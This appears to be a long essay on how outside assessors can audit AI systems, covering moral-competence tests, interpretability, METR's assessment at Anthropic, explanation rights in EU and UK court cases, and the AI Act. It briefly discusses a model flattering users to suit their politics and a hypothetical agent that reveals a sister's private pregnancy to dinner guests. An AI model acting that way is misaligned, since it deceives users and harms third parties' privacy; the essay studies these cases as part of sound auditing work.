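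Existing tests fall short because the standard moral puzzles, and experts' comments on them, are probably in language models' training data, and because small changes of format can alter the models' answers. In one case that the paper cites, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Good tests would therefore use new cases and vary the details one at a time. The verdict on a lie to one's spouse should depend on whether the lie is meant to keep a party secret, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Cultures also differ about what matters, and test design cannot remove that difficulty.

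An assessor could test the mortgage scorer in the same way, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, then pairs that differ only in income, and seeing which changes alter the risk class. She needs only black-box access to do this, even though she is examining the basis of the decision, which O'Neil thinks is not an auditor's concern. Behaviour can therefore reveal something about the reasons for a decision as well as its results. But Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change on a form as a name.

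Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared language models with people who had no training in ethics and found evidence that the choice of cases makes a large difference. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than the people on standard cases from published collections, and GPT-4o scored higher on four of five measures. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones and used no loaded words to mark the important ones. On these cases, several models did significantly worse than the people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for spotting which facts mattered fell sharply. The important facts had apparently been easier to spot in the standard cases because those cases included few others.

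Those models are old, and newer ones may well do better. The result still matters for testing, because an auditor who used only the standard cases would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the harder ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also doubt that existing evaluations capture the moral reasoning that models need in practice.

If the bank has refused people unlawfully, it has broken the commitment however good the basis for the scorer's decisions was, so performance is enough to prove the breach. Competence matters for predicting how the system will behave in future. Haas and colleagues call it probably the best evidence that a system will go on performing reliably at scale, because a system that responds to the right considerations should cope better with cases that nobody tested. Casper and colleagues want audits to provide this kind of forecast, and here researchers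 hope to get it by asking better questions rather than by examining the system's internals.

### How far outsiders can see in

Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what the internal parts of a network do, and Casper and colleagues hope that these methods could supply a kind of evidence that queries cannot. For example, a model might flatter users by changing its answers to suit their politics. A black-box auditor can only try examples, and no number of clean tests would show that the flattery is absent. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model's internal state differs between users who have revealed conservative views and those who have revealed liberal ones. If no program could use that state to distinguish the two groups, this would be evidence that the flattery is absent, because the model would have no basis for treating them differently.

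The health-risk algorithm illustrates the method's limits. Suppose auditors had looked for traces of race inside it and found none. A Black patient and a white patient with identical insurance claims would then have received identical scores, but the Black patient would probably have been sicker, since Black patients generated fewer claims for the same illness. The algorithm would have passed the inspection while underestimating Black patients' needs.

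Casper and colleagues described interpretability in 2024 as imperfect and still developing, and it has since advanced. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people can mostly understand a network's individual neurons, the small units that make it up. The standard view had been that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic researchers separately found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

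These results should make white-box audits easier, because auditors could start with units they can interpret. But the results don't yet explain a decision. An auditor might know what each of a thousand neurons responds to and still not know how those responses combined to produce a particular refusal, just as a list of everyone's duties at a bank doesn't explain why the bank rejected a particular loan.

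Outsiders have also gained more access to documents. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, describes its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies use them. METR went further with one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is a good test of what access can achieve, though its question wasn't about a moral commitment.

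METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic also shared a private version of its August risk report.

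METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own index put the speed-up at 1.9 times, though different ways of analysing them gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Scores can show that models are improving faster but not what is causing it, and METR found that much of the internal evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

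METR's access allowed it to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

The main restriction METR describes was on what it could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material.

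Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS went less deep, but the journalists published their data, which allowed a later researcher to find the error in it. Deeper access can make an audit better informed but also harder for anyone else to check. Casper and colleagues propose protecting secrets much as this assessment did, by having auditors work on site under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. But those inspectors work under international treaties, while an AI company can usually decline to invite an evaluator back, and a small bank's software supplier may never have invited one.

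### Comparing audits of the same system

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement between O'Neil and her critics about what auditors can find out with a given level of access, but they cannot settle the disagreement about what auditors should be trying to do.

The organisers would build several versions of a mortgage scorer. Some would discriminate openly, some would discriminate only in rare circumstances, some would have a badly chosen training target, and some would have no serious fault. The organisers would then randomly assign teams of auditors to four levels of access, giving every team the same time and money. The first group would get only past decisions and what happened to the applicants. The second could also query the scorer, the third would also get the documentation, and the fourth would also get the network. Each team would say whether the scorer broke the commitment,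 why, and what it would do to next year's applicants.

| Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Teams with past records find as many breaches as everyone else | O'Neil's view of what an audit needs |
| Documentation improves explanations and forecasts, but the network adds little | Requiring documents while leaving the network closed |
| Only teams with the network find the rare faults | The case for white-box access |
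| Teams with more access accuse more faultless scorers | Caution about giving auditors more than they can interpret |

Obermeyer's study suggests the second result, but it is only one case, and its algorithm was much simpler than a language model. Past records help less with systems that have many uses and short histories, so the answer may differ for them. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so the organisers would need to include some real ones, such as the cost target in Obermeyer's study.

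Regulators could gather similar evidence from ordinary audits by giving auditors the material in stages. The auditors would record a verdict, a cause and a forecast after seeing only the decisions and their outcomes, again after reading the documentation, and again after examining the network. If the verdicts seldom changed after the first stage, companies would have a fair argument for keeping their networks closed. If the forecasts improved at every stage, regulators who approved systems on past behaviour alone would be accepting a risk they could reduce.

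## Do rights themselves require knowledge of the inner workings?

So far the assessor has wanted access to a system to find evidence of a breach, but some rights are breached just by leaving people uninformed. A defendant must be able to learn the charge against her. Public administrators under EU law have a duty to give reasons, which *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes as a pillar of administrative law. These duties are much older than machine learning. But someone who asks a welfare office or a bank to explain a refusal is asking how it reached the decision, and if a model reached it, somebody has to know something about the model to answer. An assessor can therefore start from a right that has nothing to do with AI, plan to ignore the inner workings, and find that the right requires some knowledge of them.

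Ratti classes the main philosophical arguments for such rights as "ethics and AI", and rightly points out that nobody needs technical expertise to make them. But whether anyone can honour the resulting rights without technical knowledge depends on who needs the information and what for.

### What people need to know, and who needs to know it

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Josef K. goes from arrest to execution without learning the charge or the court's rules, so he cannot show that he is innocent, and he could not have avoided punishment by behaving differently. The paper's modern counterpart is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city began using a complex, proprietary model to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the ratings, and Bax asked how the city justified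 judging people by a measure it could not explain.

Both lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to contribute to the rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People have a strong interest in this ability wherever they cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them. Vredenburgh uses three conditions from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to argue that this interest supports a right. The right must protect an important interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose no greater burden than people could reasonably be asked to bear.

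The condition about cost limits how much the right can demand, because a complete account of every decision would be expensive to produce and useless to most recipients. Vredenburgh therefore asks for "functional transparency", the philosopher Kathleen Creel's term for knowing the high-level rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs. A person can know these rules without knowing how the code implements them or how the program processed her own file. The institution must also give its reasons for the rules and tell people what generally causes the outcomes it cares about, such as loan repayment. Vredenburgh adds that people are entitled to free expert help, because few can use a rule to make an appeal on their own.

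Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to contest its decisions, as an Australian case shows. The government used an algorithm to find welfare recipients who had earned too much in a given fortnight. The algorithm estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in six months, then has no work and claims benefits for the other six. The algorithm assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people in her position could contest their debt notices without learning how the computer had processed their cases.

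That rule was simple enough to write in a sentence. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on techniques for building a simpler model and testing whether it gives the same answers as the network on new cases. An outsider could do this by querying the network, without seeing its inner workings. But the two models will sometimes disagree. If the simpler model matches the mortgage scorer for 95 per cent of 2,000 applicants, the other 100 get an explanation that predicts a different result from the one they received, and some of them may have the best grounds for appeal.

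Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex for accurate rules to describe, and argues that what the right requires then depends on the stakes. If an institution is distributing serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, the right rules out systems that leave people no way to learn how to comply. If the institution is distributing benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. American law makes a similar distinction. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for every adverse credit decision, but employers have to justify a hiring practice only once statistics suggest discrimination.

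*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* questions whether anyone can extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the outcomes instead. Judging outcomes suits an external assessor and works for commitments about outcomes, but it does little for the fruit picker. Even if the government's overall record were excellent, she would still owe money because of a calculation she had no means of challenging.

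In Vredenburgh's argument, the person affected needs the information. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl focus instead on decision-makers, arguing that they owe "duties of consideration" to the people they judge. Some of these duties are epistemic, about what decision-makers believe and on what evidence, and others are practical. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties. Grant and colleagues consider such a violation a weighty but not necessarily decisive reason against using an opaque system.

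Suppose a loan officer at the imaginary bank sees a low score for a nurse who has just changed jobs. If the officer does not know whether the score already reflects the new job, she cannot tell whether adjusting for it would count it twice. She has read the file and seen the score, but it is hard to say that she has considered the nurse's case. A letter of explanation the following week would not fix this. The duty seems to require that the officer know, when she decides, what the score takes into account and why that bears on repayment.

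An assessor could find a breach of this duty just by asking the officer what the score is based on and getting no answer. If the officer did answer, only someone who knows the model could confirm that the answer was correct.

The difference between giving reasons and having them matters more now that software can write reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how one AI system might recommend a result by matching a case to similar past cases while another writes the reasons. An overworked official could sign both. Someone who was refused would then get a clear, polite letter that had little to do with why she was refused. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, see adequate reasons as a significant part of respecting people's agency, and such a letter would not provide them.

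The public also has an interest in knowing whether anyone should be using a system at all. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that operators explain an algorithm the way one would explain a chair, by what its makers designed it to do. Operators would have to disclose the system's goal, how they made that goal measurable, how well the system performs and on what data, and whether it applies the same rules to everybody.

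Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The imaginary vendor treats admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, so it trains the system to make as many correct decisions as possible. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist. A gate that admits everybody makes 49,999 correct decisions (99.998 per cent). A gate that stops the terrorist and ten innocent fans makes only 49,990, so it is worse by the vendor's measure. Security experts would object immediately if they knew how the vendor had weighted the errors, but they could study the network for a long time without finding out.

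Loi and colleagues criticize explanations of single decisions. If the bank tells an applicant that it would have accepted her with a higher income, she learns something useful, but the explanation assumes that income is a fair basis for judging her. It also leaves out how errors are distributed across groups, which is visible only across many decisions.

Ratti mentions design publicity as an example of the high-level strategies an external assessor can offer. Design publicity does not reveal the inner workings of the learned model, but much of what it would make public is still structural, such as the training target that was at fault in the American health-risk algorithm.

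It offers less to individuals. Loi and colleagues argue that if a system's design is justified and the operator uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are procedurally justified, including the mistaken ones, because perfect prediction is impossible. A bank could reasonably say this to an applicant it wrongly expected to default. But if the bank had confused her with someone of the same name, nothing it had published would help her find out. She would also need the kind of explanation Vredenburgh wants.

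### Two public authorities in court

Judges have had to decide how much of this the law already requires. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerns SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked files held by municipalities, the tax office, benefit agencies and others. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. If someone's data matched enough risk indicators, the government could issue a risk report marking them as worth investigating. It could keep the report for two years and had no duty to tell them. By the time of the hearing, the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

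Several civil society organisations and two individuals sued the State under the right to respect for private life. They suspected that SyRI used deep learning. The State replied that SyRI was a "simple decision tree". It said the system gave points for each indicator, more for less probable ones, and produced a potential hit when the total reached a cut-off. But the State would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, because people could then adjust their behaviour. The judges said they could not assess whether the State's description was correct.

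The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, pressing enough to justify some interference with private life, but the law failed because it did not strike a fair balance. Its use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so people with a risk report could hardly defend themselves, and nobody could check whether the system was picking them out for being poor or having an immigrant background. Government analysts did look for false positives, but the judges did not think this was enough, partly because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret.

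The court did not order the State to publish the algorithm. It wanted insight into the model or, failing that, "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". The judges also criticised the lack of independent review before each project, which suggests that such a review could be one of these safeguards. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

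The judges never learned how SyRI worked, and they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. They ruled against the State because it had kept the system's workings secret without doing anything to make up for the lack of transparency.

The English case, decided by the Court of Appeal six months later, is about a duty to find things out. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police for scanning crowds with live face recognition, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once at an arena. He was not on the police watchlist. Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges* notes that the police did not dispute that the cameras had probably captured his face before the system deleted it.

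Bridges won on several grounds, including that the scanning was not "in accordance with the law". Another was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased, though nobody alleged that it was. A lower court had dismissed the complaint as having "an air of unreality".

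The police relied partly on a review in which one of their officers looked at 82 correct alerts and 208 false ones. White northern Europeans made up 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones, so he concluded that there was no ethnic bias. The Court of Appeal replied that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. The officer's percentages mean that about 205 of the false alerts concerned white people and three concerned others. Suppose the cameras had scanned 100,000 white people who were not on the watchlist. If they had also scanned 1,500 others, the rate of false alerts would be about 0.2 per cent for both groups. If they had scanned only 500 others, the rate for those people would be 0.6 per cent, three times as high. The police could not tell which case was closer to the truth,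 because they deleted the faces of people who set off no alert. The deletion was a safeguard for privacy, but it also removed the evidence needed to check whether another right had been respected.

The police also relied on a statement from an employee of the software's maker, NEC. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that this was not enough to determine whether the algorithm was biased.

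The court did not decide which of them was right. It faulted the police for never trying to make sure, by checking themselves or through "independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty to NEC. Having officers check each match before acting on it was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces.

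The judges therefore wanted proof that someone had checked, but they did not specify how. A police force could send volunteers of known ethnicity past its cameras and count the false alerts. This would not require access to the network or the training data. The judges added that the duty does not require the impossible.

The duty concerns process, so a force that failed to check the software would have breached it even if later tests found no fault. If two forces used the same software in the same way with the same results, but only one had checked it, only that force would be acting lawfully. A description of what the software does would not show which force that was. But the duty binds only public authorities, so a private bank that never tested its scorer would not breach it.

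### What a refused customer can demand

Private companies in the EU have a duty closer to a right to explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people. It also entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on both provisions in cases about credit scores.

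The first concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan. If that were right, the lender, not SCHUFA, would have owed her an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports, the CJEU held in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract.

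An assessor can apply that test from outside. She has to learn how lenders use the score, which is a functional characteristic, and she could learn a good deal about that by comparing scores with lending decisions. So whether people have any right to learn about a system's logic depends on how the system is used.

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the people affected may learn, a question the CJEU took up in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that she was refused even though her credit score was good. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information.

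The CJEU held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula would not meet this requirement, since most people could not follow it. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that objects that the information contains trade secrets must turn to a regulator or court, which will weigh the competing interests.

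The Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, had also excluded technical details that the customer would not understand. But the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024) reports that, under the opinion, the explanation should also let people check its accuracy and see whether the method, the criteria and the result are consistent. Without this condition, a company could describe every factor in CK's good score in plain language, and she still would not know why it had ended in a refusal.

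The CJEU thus accepts explanations that tell a customer what would have changed the result, which Loi and colleagues find uninformative. Both positions are defensible, because the GDPR gives CK a means of contesting her own refusal, while Loi and colleagues want the public to be able to judge the whole practice. CK does not need to know the algorithm, but somebody at Dun & Bradstreet must know it fairly well for the company to be sure that the simple account it gives her is true.

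The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation for certain high-risk decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* treats this right, together with the GDPR, as part of procedural fairness. Britain, by contrast, has been moving away from the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. A proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), modelled on the American rule, would give British customers a right to reasons for any adverse credit decision, whether a person or a machine made it. This would avoid disputes about whether a score counts as a decision, and it would give people rejected on a loan officer's hunch the same right as people rejected by a neural network.

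### Decisions made on forbidden grounds

Whether a decision counts as direct discrimination depends partly on the reason for it. A lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of her ethnic origin, and under European law the lender can almost never justify this. It can sometimes justify a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage. Two lenders who refuse the same people may therefore be in very different legal positions.

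Suppose everyone in one ethnic group in a town arrived within the past two years, and everyone else has lived there longer. One lender's model marks applicants down for belonging to that group, and another's marks them down for having lived in the town for less than two years. The two lenders refuse exactly the same people. The first has broken the law, but the second can still try to show that short residence predicts default and that no fairer test would do as well.

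An assessor could not tell from the lenders' past decisions which lender used which ground, because the two models agree about everyone who actually lives in the town. She could find out by submitting an invented application from a member of the group who had lived there for ten years. The first lender would mark this applicant down and the second would not. She could therefore identify the ground without looking inside either model, provided that she could query them and that the form included ethnic origin.

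It usually isn't, because lenders know not to ask for it. The problem then is a proxy, a permitted characteristic that stands in for a forbidden one. A British case from 1990 involved a perfect proxy. Eastleigh's council let people of pensionable age swim for free, which at that time meant women from 60 and men from 65. Peter James, who was 61, had to pay 75 pence, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords held that the council had directly discriminated against him because of his sex. The pension age itself depended on sex, and the council's motive of helping pensioners made no difference.

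Postcodes seldom match a group so exactly. If 95 of every 100 people in certain postcodes belong to one ethnic group, a rule against those postcodes also affects the other five, and a court would normally look for indirect discrimination. But the discrimination can be direct if someone chose the postcodes because of who lives there. In the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, the CJEU told the tribunal that hanging the meters out of reach would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, though the meters would have been at the same height whatever the reason. Evidence of the reason would be in the company's letters and minutes or, for an AI system, in the builders' emails and design notes. These records belong to what Ratti calls structure, but a lawyer can read them without knowing any machine learning.

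A learned model complicates this, because it can find a proxy that no person chose. A network might combine names, addresses and spending into a pattern that closely tracks ethnic origin, and give people lower scores for fitting it. Whether it then refuses them "because of" their ethnic origin is unsettled. If the pattern matches ethnic origin almost exactly, one can argue that it resembles Eastleigh's pension age. One can also argue that a statistical pattern has no grounds in the legal sense, and that only its effects matter. On the first view, a court might need to know whether the network reconstructs ethnic origin or responds to something else, such as debt. Queries may not settle that, because the form has no single entry to change. Of all the demands considered here, this is the most likely to require examining the learned model itself.

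The examiner's findings may still need interpreting. Loi and colleagues point out that a model may use race to make its predictions fairer, for instance by equalising error rates between groups. A test of single cases would show that some applicants would have received a different answer had their race been different, which looks like proof of prejudice. The moral objection would be weaker than the test suggests, though a European court might well still call it direct discrimination, since the law leaves little room for helping one group at another's expense.

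### How far a right opens the box

One conclusion is that black-boxing fails by its own standard. External assessors chose to judge systems by rights, and some of those rights require information about how the systems work, so an assessor who refuses to look inside is not applying the commitment she claims to apply. The other conclusion is that the commitments still come from outside the system and also determine how much of its inner workings anyone has to examine.

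| Source of the demand | Who must know | What they must know | Must anyone examine the learned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh's right to explanation | The person affected | The general rules and the reasons for them | Not if simpler rules match it well enough |
| Duties of consideration | The decision-maker | What a score takes into account | Probably not, if good documents exist |
| Design publicity | The public | The goal, how the builders measured it, performance and consistent use | No |
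| The SyRI judgment | People affected, or a body that protects them | How the system selects people | Only if no other safeguard makes up for secrecy |
| The *Bridges* judgment | The public authority | Whether the software has an unacceptable bias | Not if outside tests are adequate |
| The Dun & Bradstreet judgment | The customer, or a regulator where there are trade secrets | Which data the company used, and how | Someone at the company may have to |
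| The ban on direct discrimination | A court | The ground of the decision | Perhaps, if the model has learned a proxy |

The table favours the second conclusion. The demands differ a great deal because the rights have different purposes, which nobody could have worked out by studying networks. The judges in the four court cases did not have to understand a model to reach a decision. The table also shows a drawback of leaving the inner workings to others, since in nearly every row somebody has to hold information that a purely functional description would leave out.

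This evidence refutes the strongest claim for black-boxing, that the inner workings make no moral difference. Under the law of direct discrimination, two lenders with the same record of decisions can differ seriously, because one has discriminated and the other has not. An assessor can still choose black-boxing as a method, but she cannot decide in advance how much to ignore. She has to ask what the particular right requires, and she may need an engineer to tell her whether the bank's answer is adequate.

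The second conclusion risks becoming true by definition, because whenever someone has to examine a system's inner workings, a defender can reply that an outside commitment must have required it. Learned proxies are a difficulty for that reply. The old ban on discrimination does not settle whether a pattern in a network counts as the ground of a decision, and people had to learn what networks do before they could see that the law left this open. In such cases, knowledge of the inner workings helps to decide what the commitment means, as well as whether someone has broken it.

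The courts' approach does give an assessor a practical advantage. The Dutch State lost because it would not disclose enough, and the Welsh police lost because they had not asked. An assessor can ask the bank how its scorer reaches decisions and what tests the bank has run. If the bank does not answer, that alone may show that it has breached a duty to explain or to check. If it gives a full and fluent answer, she has the harder task of finding out whether the answer is true.

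The bank might also answer, sincerely, that nobody can explain the scorer. The State in the SyRI case could not say that, because it was withholding something it knew. On Vredenburgh's account, this would not excuse the bank if people are entitled to a mortgage on fair terms. The bank would have to replace the network with a model it could explain, and it would need its engineers to find out how many more loans would then go wrong.

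## Can a system with no fixed purpose be judged by its function?

The bank may be unable to explain how its scorer works, but everybody knows what the scorer is for. An assessor can use that purpose to decide which rights to consider and which alternatives to compare. She can't start that way with a general-purpose model, because it has no single intended use. The model behind a chatbot may draft a wedding speech, explain a blood test and correct a tax form.

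In Ratti's example, a student uses generated text for an essay. The student, not the company that built the system, chose that goal. If the university bans such help, the student has broken a rule, but it is hard to say what that implies about the system. A lecturer could have asked for the same 1,500 words as a specimen for the class to criticise, and nobody would have done anything wrong.

In the mortgage case, one organisation chose the goal, ran the system and answered for the results. Here the company decides roughly what the system can do, and millions of users decide what to do with it. In a footnote, Ratti mentions a possible refinement, which is to distinguish effect functions (roughly, what a thing brings about) from purpose functions (roughly, what people want it for). This would help with the essay, because the company may not share the student's purpose, but it can foresee that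 many students will hand in generated essays and has some influence over how many do.

### Duties that depend on capability

The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act depend largely on a system's intended purpose, so they do not fit a model that has none. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. It defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Providers must document these models and give those firms the information they need. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and reduce the risks they find.

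Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if technical tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations, *C*, from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of words or word fragments in the training data, *D*:

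*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, while training one with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The calculation does not depend on what anyone will use the model for.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through products that other firms build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In September 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, the published text of Article 51 still had the same threshold and definitions.

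The Omnibus changed who supervises products built on these models. According to the European Parliament, the EU's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, where the same provider develops both the model and the system built on it, and now also where the two providers belong to the same group. According to *General-purpose AI models*, which draws on the amended text, providers of models with systemic risk can follow an approved code of practice or a European standard, or else must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

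The Act is better understood as extending the functional approach, from what a system does to what it could do, than as abandoning it. Training computation is a structural measurement, but it matters here only as evidence of capability. The harms on the list are also ones that societies cared about long before they had AI. Computation will become a less accurate proxy as better methods achieve the same capability with less of it, which is why Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

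This extension makes a verdict harder to reach. People breach rights by doing something or failing to do it, so a model's capability to write threatening letters does not by itself breach anyone's rights. The proportionality test weighs one measure against one aim, which makes it hard to apply to a model that may serve thousands of aims. The law can require a provider to look for dangers and reduce them, but this involves judging risk and does not establish whether the provider has respected or violated people's privacy.

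### Agents that choose their own steps

In 2026 OpenAI and Meta both opened personal agents to the public. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Users give an agent a goal but often not the steps towards it.

Suppose a man asks his agent to arrange a birthday dinner for his sister. The agent searches his email for her friends and finds a message in which she tells him she is pregnant. It books a restaurant that can cater for her and explains the choice in its invitation to eight guests. The dinner goes well, but eight people now know something she had told only her brother.

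The invitation does not fit easily into Ratti's scheme of tasks and goals. It is best described as a means. It is more than a bare output because, unlike the bank's risk class, it does harm without anyone acting on it, and it is not the goal because the brother never wanted the guests to know. People have long judged means separately from ends, and the sister would have had the same complaint if a human assistant had sent the same invitation.

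A functional description of an agent needs to include the actions it takes along the way as well as its tasks and goals. If an agent is asked to arrange a dinner, an assessor cannot judge it just by whether the dinner took place. She needs a log of its searches, messages and payments. She can still treat the model as a black box, because the log records what the agent did, not how it works inside. Assessing the agent before release is harder, because it chooses its steps for each errand and nobody can list them in advance. She can only give it a sample of errands and see what it does.

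### Assessing one use at a time

The simplest response is to assess each use separately and never the model as a whole. A hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions has a task, a goal and legal duties to its patients. A recruiter who uses the same model to rank job applicants has different ones. The AI Act partly supports this approach, since a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. The approach also puts the blame for the essay on the student, as most people would.

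Judging a system separately for each use works well when an organisation is responsible for that use, but much chatbot use is private. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait both chooses the use and bears the risk, and won't carry out an impact assessment first.

Separate assessments can also miss a fault that all the uses share. Suppose 500 organisations build services on a model that gives bad advice in 4 per cent of conversations with people who write fluent English and 6 per cent of those with people who do not. If each organisation tests 100 conversations from each group, it will find bad advice in four from the first and six from the second, on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their combined results would show bad advice in about 2,000 conversations from the first group and 3,000 from the second, out of 50,000 each, and chance could not plausibly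 explain that difference. To find the fault, somebody has to combine the results or test the model itself.

### Judging a system by its role

A chatbot may have no fixed purpose, but it has something like a job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should meet the normative standards appropriate to their social roles. They reject the more usual aim of satisfying people's preferences, because preferences change, sometimes under the influence of addiction or oppression, and because people can want things that nobody should help them get. They also argue that training already relies on such standards. The people who compare a model's answers for a developer usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they personally prefer.

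They suggest judging a general-purpose system against the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It understands that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulation. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wishes others harm out of anger, and might refuse a request to harm others directly.

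This standard handles the birthday dinner well. A good assistant does not pass on a secret it comes across while running an errand, so nobody had to foresee that email. The standard also makes performance harder to separate from morality than it is for a mortgage scorer, because an assistant's job is more like a doctor's, and doing it well includes refusing to do some things.

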